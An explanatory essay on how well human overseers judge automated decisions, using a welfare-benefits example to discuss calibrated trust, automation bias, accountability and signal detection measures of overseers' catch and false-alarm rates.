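# Can a human overseer be trusted to judge a machine's decisions? Calibration and human oversight

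## What does a human overseer do, and what is calibrated trust?

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person reviews what the system produces and can change it or stop it. Hospitals, courts and welfare offices use it, usually as a safeguard against the system's mistakes. How well it works depends on how well the person can tell the system's good decisions from its bad ones and recognise when their own judgement is the better guide.

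Suppose a welfare claimant reports a change in earnings. A computer system works out that the payment should stop, and an official sees the proposed decision on a screen, with one button to accept it and another to replace it. This example is invented, but real arrangements come close to it. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the British Department for Work and Pensions was testing an AI model that selects claims for review under Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. The model does not decide the claims, and the department said that staff would make all the decisions. A month earlier, in a written answer published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department had said that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. Such assurances establish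 who decides, but not how well that person decides.

An overseer is a person an institution assigns to review an automated system's outputs, with the power to change or stop them. An override is the overseer's decision to replace the machine's output with their own. The machine can be right or wrong, and the overseer can accept or override its output, so each case has four possible outcomes.

| | The official accepts | The official overrides |
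|---|---|---|
| **The machine is right** | A correct decision stands | Under-reliance: a wrong decision replaces a correct one |
| **The machine is wrong** | Over-reliance: the error reaches the claimant | The official catches the error |

Suppose the system decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 of them wrong. Its error rate, the share of its decisions that are wrong before anyone reviews them, is 10%. The official catches 40 of the 100 errors and misses 60. Of the 900 correct decisions, the official accepts 855 and overturns 45. If the only choice is to pay or to stop paying, each of those 45 becomes a wrong decision, so the office ends up with 105 wrong decisions, five more than before the review.

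In *From Process to Evidence*, an analysis of the New York courts' rules on AI, Williams (2026) reduces good review to two measurable rates, how often the reviewer accepts correct output and how often the reviewer catches incorrect output. For the official above, these rates are 95% and 40%. Williams considers the catch rate more critical, which makes sense for lawyers, because a court may sanction them over one invented citation. In the welfare office, the rate of accepting correct decisions matters at least as much. With 900 correct decisions and 100 wrong ones, the official wrongly rejects nine more decisions for each percentage point the acceptance rate falls, but catches only one more error for each point the catch rate rises.

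These rates depend on the overseer's sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell the machine's wrong outputs from its right ones. The criterion is how much evidence of error the overseer requires before overriding the machine. If a manager tells the official to be tougher on the machine, the official may lower the criterion with no change in sensitivity. The official might then catch 60 errors instead of 40 but, on the usual model of such judgements, would also overturn about 115 correct decisions instead of 45.

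### Approving, monitoring and stepping in

The official with two buttons must approve each decision, and nothing happens to the claim until they press one. Other overseers monitor the machine as it acts by itself, and can step in. Engineers often call the approver "in the loop" and the monitor "on the loop". A monitor who does nothing has in effect accepted whatever the machine did.

Failures of monitoring, where people only have to notice an error rather than approve a decision, can therefore go on for a long time. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on why people do or do not rely on machines, describes the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The review also cites the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did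 not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft.

Both kinds of overseer fit the definition that Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, written after a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. They describe oversight as a deliberate activity, so an institution has to give someone the job and train them for it. The goal is to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The overseer monitors the system and intervenes when necessary, which can mean overriding a decision, halting a process, flagging a case, passing it to someone senior, or having the system retrained. This requires enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do so. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, which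 leaves only an illusion of human control.

They also spread the work over several people. In their medical examples, a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient, a system designer watches for a decline in the model's performance across many patients, and a compliance officer orders retraining based on patients' reports. The same division makes sense for benefits. An official who sees one file at a time is unlikely to notice that the system stops payments to self-employed people twice as often as it should, while an analyst with a year of decisions could find it in an afternoon.

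Gaube and colleagues name three aims of human oversight, in rising order of difficulty. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the machine fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For example, if the benefit system cannot read a handwritten tenancy agreement, it passes the claim to the official, who needs to know enough about the case to take it over safely. Error detection is harder because the machine gives no sign of trouble, so the official has to find the inadequate decision and choose whether to override it. Success depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can spot them, and whether the available interventions work.

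Some errors in a document are much easier to detect than others. Williams separates errors that are present in an output, such as a fabricated citation, from omissions. A reader can check a fabricated citation against the record. But nothing on the page indicates that a citation is missing, so the reader can find the omission only by redoing the work the machine was meant to do. Similarly, an official reviewing a benefit decision can compare a misread payslip with the original, but nothing in the file shows that the system never considered a disability payment.

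The most demanding aim is synergy, where the person steps in when the machine is wrong, leaves its good decisions alone, and the two together do better than either would alone. This last condition is usually called complementarity. If the machine alone gets 90% of claims right and the official alone gets 85%, a pair that gets 93% right meets the condition. A pair that gets 88% right does not, because it does better than the official alone but worse than the machine alone.

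What counts as success depends on the institution's aim and on how much harm each mistake does. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and a count of errors leaves out severity. The official who turned 100 errors into 105 might still have done some good if the 40 errors they caught would have left families without rent money and the 45 they introduced were small overpayments.

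### Trust, reliance and confidence

Research on automation distinguishes trust from reliance, though the two are nearly the same in everyday speech. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a person or system will perform well. Lee and See add that trust matters only where the outcome is uncertain and the person who trusts has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a judgement, whether the machine's or one's own.

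Suppose an official trusts the benefit system to be right on 70 claims in 100 but, with four minutes for each file, accepts 98 proposals in 100. The official's reliance on the system is then higher than their trust in it. A colleague expects the system to be right on 95 claims in 100 but must fully recalculate every stopped payment by hand, and so hardly ever acts on the machine's figure. Lee and See explain such gaps by a chain that leads from beliefs to attitudes, then to intentions and finally to behaviour. Trust is an attitude in this chain, and workload, self-confidence, lack of time and the effort involved can all intervene before the official acts.

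Asking officials how much they trust a system is therefore a poor way to find out how they use it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. In the definition they adopt, appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. An official who accepts everything from a very accurate system will have a good record, but Raees and Papangelis would call that compliance, and it gives no protection if the system gets worse.

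Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the trusted party is on the task at hand. If the system gets 90 claims in 100 right and the official expects about 90, the official's trust is calibrated. An official who expects 99 overtrusts the system, and one who expects 70 distrusts it.

Calibrated confidence is different from calibrated trust. Confidence is calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so that 80% of the claims given a probability of 80% turn out to be true. Suppose the official writes "80% sure the machine is wrong" on 50 files over a year. If the machine was wrong on 40 of them, the official's confidence is calibrated. If it was wrong on 25, the official is overconfident. A machine can also have calibrated confidence if it attaches probabilities to its outputs and they match how often those outputs are correct.

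A person can have calibrated trust in a system without calibrated confidence in their own judgment, or the reverse. The overconfident official may know that the system gets 90 claims in 100 right and still overturn too many of its decisions, because being "80% sure" feels like a good reason to overturn one, even though the official is right only about half the time at that level of confidence. An official with calibrated trust in the system as a whole may also have no idea which ten decisions in each hundred are wrong.

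### Where the ideas came from

Most of this vocabulary developed around industrial plants and aircraft. Bonnie Muir's 1987 paper on trust between people and machines applied accounts of trust between people to those who work with automated aids. In *The more you know*, a study of automated driving, Kraus (2019) credits Muir with the idea of calibrated trust, a state in which a user's trust corresponds exactly to the system's capabilities and performance. Muir advised designers to let operators see how the machine reaches its results, tell them plainly where its competence ends, and leave them the authority to divide up the work. Where trust is still poorly calibrated, Muir recommended finding and correcting the mistaken belief behind it.

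Ten years later, Parasuraman and Riley classified how people and automation go wrong together. They define use as an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. They attribute disuse mainly to false alarms, which become more common when designers forget how rare the event they want to detect is.

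When faults are rare, even a model that detects most of them can flag mostly sound claims. The department's answer to UK Parliament put the level of benefit fraud in Britain at 2.2%. A model looking for a fault with a similar frequency, 2 claims in 100, might flag 90% of the faulty claims and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones. Among 1,000 claims, it would flag 18 faulty ones and 98 sound ones. An official checking the flagged claims would find nothing wrong in about five out of six, and after a few weeks may well stop looking hard at any of them, which would be disuse of a model that detects nine faults in ten.

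Parasuraman and Riley's last category is abuse, which occurs when designers or managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the remaining operators, who are left to do whatever the machine doesn't. Abuse encourages misuse and disuse. An office that installs the benefit system, dismisses half its officials and gives the rest 200 files a day has made over-reliance nearly certain, and it would be odd to blame the officials' character for it.

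Lee and See took up misuse and disuse in 2004 and asked what sort of trust would prevent them. Their answer has three measures.

Calibration is the match between trust and capability. Resolution is how far trust moves when capability changes. Suppose the benefit system gets 95% of claims right under the old rules and only 65% after Parliament changes them. One official's expectation falls from 94% to 68%, which is good resolution. Another's falls only from 82% to 78%. The second official's trust was too low before the change and too high after it, but it looks perfectly calibrated over the whole period because their average expectation and the machine's average performance are both 80%.

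Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments. Suppose the system is right 98% of the time when it checks identity documents and 70% of the time when it estimates self-employed income. An official who assumes it is right 85% of the time on both tasks trusts it too little on documents and too much on income. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for matching trust to each function separately. Temporal specificity means adjusting trust as the machine's reliability changes. An official who works out in June that the rule change in January damaged the system has resolution but lacks temporal specificity, because their trust adjusted five months late.

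Lee and See divide the grounds for trusting a machine into performance (what it has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Purpose is easy to overlook. A model built to select claims for review may do so very well, but that record gives an official no reason to treat a flag as a finding of fraud.

Automation bias and algorithm aversion are two further tendencies that miscalibrate trust and reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deference to a system even when contradictory evidence is available. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. A wrong outcome does not by itself show either tendency. An official who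 carefully weighs all the evidence and still accepts a bad decision has over-relied on the machine in that case but has not shown automation bias.

All of these definitions assume that someone can eventually tell whether the machine was right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that for many decisions no one can. They imagine a hiker in a storm who asks an AI tool for the shorter path. The tool answers correctly, but the hiker takes the path, finds no shelter, slips and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the answer but had asked the wrong question. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems but think researchers have applied it far beyond them.

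Some questions in a benefit claim have a definite answer, such as whether the rent is £800, but others are partly a matter of judgement. Two careful officials may differ on whether two people who share a flat live together as a couple. In such cases an institution can treat a tribunal's ruling as the correct answer and measure trust against it, but it is then measuring agreement with the tribunal. The objection narrows the range of decisions for which calibrated trust has a clear meaning, but that range is still large.

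### Three judgements at stake

The official's choice to accept or override the machine's decision depends on at least two expectations, which are how likely the machine is to be right about this claim and how likely the official is to be right. Lee and See have good reason to treat self-confidence as separate from trust in the machine, because the official has to compare the two. Suppose an official knows that the machine gets 90% of claims right and believes that they get 95% right themselves, when they actually get 75%. Their trust in the machine is well calibrated, but they will still override it when they should not, because they overestimate their own accuracy.

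The institution also makes a judgement. Somebody in the department decided that the system was safe to use because officials would review its decisions, and that judgement relies on an estimate, stated or not, of how many errors the officials catch. The estimate can be wrong even if every official has a sound view of the machine and of themselves. Suppose the system gets 10% of claims wrong, and the department assumes that its officials catch four in five of these errors when they actually catch two in five. The department then expects 20 errors in every 1,000 claims to reach claimants, but 60 do.

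## Is trusting an overseer the same kind of problem as trusting a machine?

When officials review a benefit system's decisions, their department relies on them much as they rely on the system, and it can make the same two mistakes. It over-relies on the officials if it puts a poor system into service expecting them to catch the errors, and they miss too many. It under-relies on them if it ignores sound objections. For example, an official might report that the system misreads agency workers' payslips, and a manager might put this down to a dislike of computers, so the errors continue until a tribunal notices them months later.

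Over-reliance on overseers is easier to overlook than over-reliance on a machine, because nobody has to write down the assumption that overseers will catch errors. In Monash University's *AI blind spot*, the economist Rigissa Megalokonomou describes the "standard reassurance" that a human will check the AI's work. This reassurance can leave an institution worse off than having no overseers. The department's system made 100 errors in every 1,000 claims, and the department expected its officials to miss 20 of them, but they missed 60. Without officials to check the claims, the department would have rejected the system if it would tolerate no more than 30 errors.

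### Performance, process and purpose in a person

Lee and See's three grounds for trusting a machine are its performance (what it has done), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what it is for). These transfer easily to people because they correspond to grounds that researchers had already found in trust between people. Lee and See match performance with ability, process with integrity, and purpose with benevolence. Integrity here means keeping to acceptable principles, and benevolence means having motives that agree with those of the person giving the trust.

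An overseer's performance is how often they catch the machine's wrong decisions and how often they accept its correct ones. Both rates can only be measured on cases with a known answer. Twenty years of deciding claims by hand is experience in a different task, and a lack of complaints may only mean that claimants gave up. Institutions often base their trust on the overseer's role instead. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession, and a department may trust its officials in the same way without having checked any individual official's results.

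Evidence about process would show how the official reaches a decision, such as whether they open the payslip before pressing "accept", whether they work out their own answer before looking at the machine's, and whether they would decide the same claim differently if it carried another surname. A department can check these things with screen logs and test files. It could also ask officials for their reasons, but reasons are weaker evidence than they seem. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees using a small number of cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. A judge may therefore sincerely give a long and thoughtful explanation for a decision that a few facts would have predicted.

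A person's purpose is what they are trying to achieve, and much of the evidence for it is what their job rewards. If an office promotes people for clearing 200 files a day, and each override takes an extra half-hour of paperwork, its officials have good reason to clear files without overriding the machine. Lee and See report that trust based on understanding someone's motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance. This can help an institution, but it may also lead the institution to keep trusting well-meaning officials long after their results have become poor.

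### Do people face an easier test?

Regulators often require explanations for algorithmic decisions that they have never required for human ones. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that this double standard is hard to justify. The reasons a judge or an official gives justify the decision but do not reveal the mental process behind it, which includes hunches, first impressions and prejudices that the person may be unable to detect. Some of the reasons may be rationalisations found afterwards. An algorithm's decisions can be explained at a similar level, for instance by listing which factors counted most or what would have had to be different for a claim to succeed. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on who or what decides. They would allow a stricter standard for machines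 where machines could become far more accurate and fair than people.

Their premise has some support from psychology. Writing for the British Psychological Society, Young (2022) describes work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

A single standard for people and machines applies to the overseer too, though the argument reads at first as a plea to go easier on algorithms. Zerilli and colleagues would accept proof of qualifications for decisions with little at stake. When the stakes are high, they want ongoing monitoring of performance, whether a person or a machine does the work. A decision that can leave a family unable to pay its rent is surely high-stakes, so the official who reviews it needs a performance audit as much as the system does.

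In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that people are opaque but thinks their opacity is safer. Human thought processes evolved slowly and are much the same from person to person, so other people know roughly how they go wrong. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals, so they may discriminate in ways that are new and harder to detect. An experienced manager knows that a tired official may skim files or favour claimants who remind them of a relative. But a model might stop payments to everyone whose landlord uses a particular template for tenancy agreements, which the manager wouldn't think to check.

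This is a good reason to demand more of the machine, but the official still needs to be examined. Familiar errors can be frequent, and a department can know that people get tired without knowing how many bad decisions its own staff let through on a Friday afternoon. Checking a machine's output is also a fairly new job, so long experience of how officials decide claims may be a poor guide to how they review a machine's decisions.

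Other philosophers argue that the double standard is justified because people can inspect and change an algorithm's design, which makes them more responsible for it. In 2018 a Boeing 737 Max crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor led the stability software to push the nose down. To explain the crash, investigators had to know that the software relied so heavily on one sensor, and engineers could then change that. Nobody can redesign an official in this way, although a department can change the official's workload, screen and incentives.

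People also generalise differently from a machine's failure than from a person's. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that one AI's immoral act changed people's moral view of AIs in general more than one person's immoral act changed their view of people in general. Some of this is reasonable, because every office that runs the same model has the same fault, whereas one official's lapse is weak evidence about other officials. But it isn't reasonable to distrust a model that reads payslips because an unrelated chatbot insulted somebody.

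### Fatigue, careers and blame

An official's reliability changes over the day in a way that a computer program's usually does not. Someone who catches 60% of errors in the morning and 20% in the late afternoon may average 40% over the year, which is too low for the morning and too high for the late afternoon.

Officials also have careers to protect. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that people may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility, or because they lack time or skill. Suppose an official thinks a proposed decision is 60% likely to be wrong, so overriding it is the more accurate choice. Suppose also that the office holds the official fully to blame for a mistaken override, but only half to blame for a mistaken acceptance. The expected blame is then 0.4 for overriding (a 40% chance of full blame) and 0.3 for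 accepting (a 60% chance of half the blame). An official who wants to avoid blame will accept the decision, and will override only when more than two-thirds sure that the machine is wrong. Assigning blame this way raises the official's criterion for overriding, even though the office has given no instruction to change it.

An official, however, can explain a decision to a tribunal, answer questions about it and face consequences for a careless answer. A language model can also give reasons, but it can't lose its job if they are bad. Expecting to defend a decision may make an official more careful, provided that accepting the machine's answer needs as much defence as rejecting it.

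### A check that depends on what it checks

If a machine gets 10% of claims wrong, an official working alone gets 15% wrong, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 1.5% of claims. Institutions that rely on a second check expect something like this. But the errors can be related, because a blurred payslip can mislead both of them and a reviewing official usually sees the machine's answer before forming their own.

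Overseers can also count the same evidence twice when they combine their own judgment with a machine's. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists treated their own information and the AI's prediction as statistically independent. If a radiologist and an AI both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

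An overseer's catch rate can also fall because the machine has improved. "Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem" describes this as part of the control problem, the tendency of people who supervise a reliable system to become complacent or to defer to it too readily. People stay alert when the system is plainly bad, but not when it is nearly always right. According to the paper, the tendency affects experts as well as novices, and training does little to remove it.

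Suppose, as before, that a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 claims and the official catches 40 of them, so 60 get through. The department then buys a better system that makes only 70 errors, but the official relaxes and catches just 7, so 63 get through and the results are slightly worse. If the new system makes only 20 errors, however, claimants are better off even if the official catches none of them. The four researchers accept this, and think complacency hardly matters once a system is nearly perfect. The danger comes from systems that are good enough to make people complacent but still make many mistakes.

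For high-stakes decisions, they therefore advise against using such systems unless they make considerably fewer errors than a proficient expert. They prefer to divide the task so that the person has something absorbing to do and the machine handles only what it does extremely well. One of their examples is New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which pays for treatment after accidents and accepts about 96% of claims. In 2018 it was planning a system that could accept straightforward claims but had to pass the rest to staff. Because the system could not decline claims, no claimant could lose a payment because an official missed its mistake.

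### The same mark from a machine and from a colleague

Officials also review other officials' work, so it matters whether they are worse at reviewing a machine's. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 serving teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the answer's five parts were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. About half the teachers saw an answer with four correct parts, for which the fair mark was 8, and the rest saw one with a single correct part, for which it was 2. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the 5 came from a colleague and told the rest that it came from an algorithmic grading system. They measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

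Where the 5 was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had set it and 1.59 points if they thought an algorithm had, a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties, the difference was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which Goulas and colleagues describe as a 22% larger gap. Where the 5 was too generous, the average gaps were about 1.9 points for the colleague and 1.8 for the algorithm, and the difference was not statistically significant.

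Teachers corrected the suggested mark poorly whether they thought it came from a colleague or an AI, and the AI label made them somewhat worse only when the mark was too harsh. The suggested mark was three points too low or too high. Teachers who thought a colleague had set it removed, on average, a little over half of a harsh error and about a third of a generous one, even with the list of right and wrong answers in front of them. No group marked the same exercise without a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how much the suggested 5 influenced them. Still, the result supports treating the two kinds of review as similar problems, because people under-correct a human colleague too.

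Goulas and colleagues suggest that the label affects how teachers treat harsh errors in particular because severity makes an algorithm look competent. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47% (they estimated the two separately, so the shares overlap). But the teachers answered the questions about ability and responsibility after they had given their marks, and in both scenarios they rated the human grader's ability above the algorithm's. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the algorithm because they thought it was more able, so the evidence for the label's effect is stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

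The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, held postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain. An institution therefore has no reason to expect better checking from overseers chosen for their confidence with technology. Real marking has no list of right answers to check against, and Goulas and colleagues think that ambiguity and time pressure could either increase deference or prompt more independent judgement.

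### Who checks the checker?

Suppose the department appoints a senior officer to review its officials. The senior officer also gets tired and has career interests, so the department needs grounds for trusting them too. If it hires an auditor to check the senior officer, it then needs grounds for trusting the auditor.

If each layer of reviewers rechecks one case in twenty from the layer below, all the layers together add little more than 5% to the work, however many there are. The main difficulty is that each new verdict is only as good as the person who gives it, and the layers may share blind spots. Two reviewers who each catch 40 errors in 100 will together miss 36 if their misses are unrelated, but 60 if the second misses everything the first missed. People also tend to make less effort when they know somebody else is doing the same job, which psychologists call social loafing.

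An institution can end the chain of oversight by declaring one office final, as legal systems do with a supreme court. This settles disputes, but the final ruling can still be wrong. The institution could also make the chain circular by having a second machine check the officials who check the first. This may catch many errors, unless both machines learned from the same flawed records.

A measured track record ends the chain because it compares the official's decisions with known answers instead of relying on somebody's opinion of the official. The department alters the figures in 100 files, mixes them into a year's work, and finds that the official caught 40. Counting the catches doesn't require good judgement about benefits or about the official, and anyone who doubts the count can repeat it. Some trust is still necessary. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, the official must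 not know which files contain them, and somebody has to keep honest records. But each of these is easier to verify than whether the official has good judgement. A senior officer's second opinion is no easier to verify than the first, because it comes from doing the same task again.

The method has limits. A department can plant only the errors it has thought of, and a record made with last year's system may not apply to this year's. Where a tribunal's ruling has to stand in for the correct answer, trust still rests on an authority. Even so, a record gives a department a better basis for trust than faith in its staff. The legal scholar Johann Laux has the same aim in proposing institutions designed to distrust their overseers.

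### Reasons other than accuracy

Many people would want a person involved even if the record showed that the person made the decisions slightly worse. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* notes that people may view human decisions as more legitimate than those of a rule or an algorithm, and as morally superior.

A claimant's payment stops because £900 has appeared in her bank account, and she wants to explain that it was a loan from her sister for a funeral. If the rules exempt such loans, hearing her improves accuracy. If they don't, the payment will stop anyway, but suppose an official with the power to decide otherwise listens to her and tells her why the rule applies. Unlike an automatic letter, this lets her answer the case against her and makes someone consider what the decision means for her. On this view, the department owes her that because she is a person with a life to run, and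 would owe it even if it never changed an outcome.

The Greek teachers raised a similar point. Of the comments with reservations about AI grading, three in four were about its inability to consider individual circumstances and one in four about technical limits. One teacher asked how to grade a child from Egypt who would be married off at 12 if held back a year. A more accurate grading system would not resolve this teacher's concern, because the teacher doubts that an accurate grade is what the child most needs.

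These are strong reasons, and a low catch rate does not refute them. But they apply only under certain conditions, which a lot of oversight fails to meet. An official who spends four minutes on each file and never speaks to a claimant has not given anyone a hearing. The claimant with the funeral loan needs a hearing, or an appeal to someone with time and authority, and that person need not be the one who reviews the machine's outputs. Accuracy also matters to her. In the office where review increased the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 105, a defender of human involvement owes an explanation to the people affected by the extra five.

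Accountability is perhaps the most common of these reasons. If a decision ruins someone, a person should have to answer for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because a machine cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice, but she is concerned about which person ends up answering. She compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

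At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps and made a partial meltdown worse. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident. Newspapers still blamed human error. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, yet the local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charges against the safety driver.

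Elish does not claim that operators are always blameless or that they always take the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer was blamed. Those accidents came to light after months of inquiry, and the technicians could not have seen the fault. Elish expects crumple zones to form mainly in the days after a highly publicised accident. Her evidence is a few famous cases and the American press coverage of them, so it cannot show how common the pattern is. But it does show that an institution can have someone to hold responsible even when that person was not the one in control.

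Accountability therefore counts in favour of an overseer only if the overseer had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm. If a family loses its home after a payment is wrongly stopped, the official's name is on the file, even though the department chose the system and set the four-minute limit. The department can discipline the official and leave the system and the time limit unchanged for the next official.

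## How can an overseer's reliability be measured?

If a department scores its officials only on the machine errors they catch, an official who overrides every decision will get the best score, despite also overturning every decision the machine gets right. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, instead propose using signal detection theory, which separates an overseer's skill at spotting errors from their readiness to object.

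Signal detection theory comes from research on the senses, where an observer must judge whether a faint signal is present or there is only noise. In oversight, the signal is a mistake by the machine, and the overseer reports it by overriding the decision. Overriding a wrong decision is a hit, and accepting one is a miss. Overriding a right decision is a false alarm, and accepting one is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong decisions that the overseer overrides, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right decisions that the overseer overrides. An official who overrides 40% of wrong decisions and accepts 95% of right ones has an H of 40% and an F of 5%.

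Suppose each file leaves the official with an impression of how suspicious the proposed decision looks. Wrong decisions look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, since a correct decision may rest on an odd-looking payslip and a wrong one may look ordinary. On a graph of suspicion, the right decisions form one hump and the wrong decisions form another, higher on the scale. *Beyond detection rate* explains that the criterion is the point on this scale past which the observer reports a signal. An official who raises the criterion makes fewer false alarms but also gets fewer hits. To improve both, the official has to move the humps further apart, for instance by opening the original payslip.

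Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two humps:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(10%) is about −1.28. An overseer with an H of 60% and an F of 10% has a d′ of 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.53. An overseer who overrides right and wrong decisions equally often has a d′ of zero, even if they catch many errors. The formula assumes both humps are bell curves of the same width. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes this as the assumption of simple models.

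The same two rates also give the criterion, which is minus half the sum of z(H) and z(F). For this overseer it is about 0.51, and a positive value means the overseer leans towards acceptance.

Langer and colleagues extend the method from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, but an institution must then choose a standard of fairness before anyone can tell whether an overseer has correctly flagged an unfair output. Suppose a system stops payments for 6% of private tenants and 3% of council tenants. An official who thinks the two rates should be equal will see an error, but one who thinks people in the same circumstances should get the same decision can't tell without comparing the tenants' circumstances.

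### When review adds errors

Suppose a machine makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 500 of them wrong. An overseer overrides 60% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones. The overseer corrects 300 errors and misses 200, but also overrides 950 of the 9,500 right decisions. Because each decision is a yes or a no, each of those 950 overrides turns a right answer into a wrong one. The overseer therefore increases the total number of errors from 500 to 1,150.

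The same sum works for any overseer. If e is the machine's error rate, the overseer corrects a share H·e of all decisions and spoils a share F·(1 − e). Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

H·e > F·(1 − e)

With an error rate of 5% and a hit rate of 60%, the left side is 3%. F must then stay below 3% divided by 95%, or about 3.2%, and this overseer's F is three times that. If the machine were wrong 20% of the time, F could be as high as 15%, and the same overseer would reduce the errors in 10,000 decisions from 2,000 to 1,600. If it were wrong 1% of the time, F would have to stay below about 0.6%. An overseer who reduced errors when the office bought the system can therefore start adding them after an upgrade makes the machine more accurate, even if the overseer's hit rate and F stay the same.

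Oversight reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, only 300 of the 1,250 are right, or 24%. This overseer does much better than chance, since 1,250 random overrides would have left 1,625 errors, but still leaves more errors than having no overseer. As the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warns, adding a person to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes.

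The rule assumes that whoever spots an error also knows the right answer. This is true for yes-or-no decisions, but an official who rightly rejects a payment of £412 may replace it with another wrong figure. If only three-quarters of the overseer's corrections were right, F would have to stay below about 2.4%.

It also treats all errors as equally bad. If a missed error does harm M and overturning a correct decision does harm W, review reduces total harm when H·e·M is greater than F·(1 − e)·W. In the example, that happens once a missed error does about 3.2 times as much harm as a wrong override (950 divided by 300). A department could reasonably accept 950 small, recoverable overpayments to save 300 families from losing their rent money, but it should make that choice knowing that its officials add more errors than they remove.

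### How much evidence should an override need?

The rates of 60% and 10% describe this overseer at one criterion, and the same person could use another. If the two kinds of error do equal harm, the overseer should override only when the machine is more likely to be wrong than right. Before the overseer opens a file, the odds are 19 to 1 that the machine is right, so the evidence in the file must be more than 19 times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a right one to justify an override.

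Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the general formula. If only the harm of each mistake counts, it reduces to

threshold = (1 − e)/e × W/M

The overseer in the example overrides once the evidence is about 2.2 times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a correct one. At that point the chance that the machine is wrong is only about 10%. The table shows how this overseer would perform at other criteria with the same d′ of 1.53.

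| Overrides once the chance of error reaches | Errors caught, of 500 | Right decisions overturned, of 9,500 | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 50% | 62 | 34 | 472 |
| 20% | 200 | 350 | 650 |
| 10% (the overseer above) | 300 | 950 | 1,150 |
| 4.5% | 400 | 2,319 | 2,419 |

With the best criterion, the overseer overrides about one decision in a hundred, catching about 62 of the 500 errors and introducing about 34 new ones. The other 438 errors get through, but nobody with this sensitivity could leave fewer errors in total. A low override rate can therefore be rational and does not by itself show automation bias, though an auditor who saw these figures would probably suspect it.

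An official can be biased even if they override as often as their evidence warrants, because sensitivity (d′) depends partly on effort. An official who never opens the payslips has so little evidence that they may well be right to override hardly anything, but their bias lies in not looking at the payslips. A department could test for this by comparing the official's usual d′ with their d′ when they have to work out an answer first.

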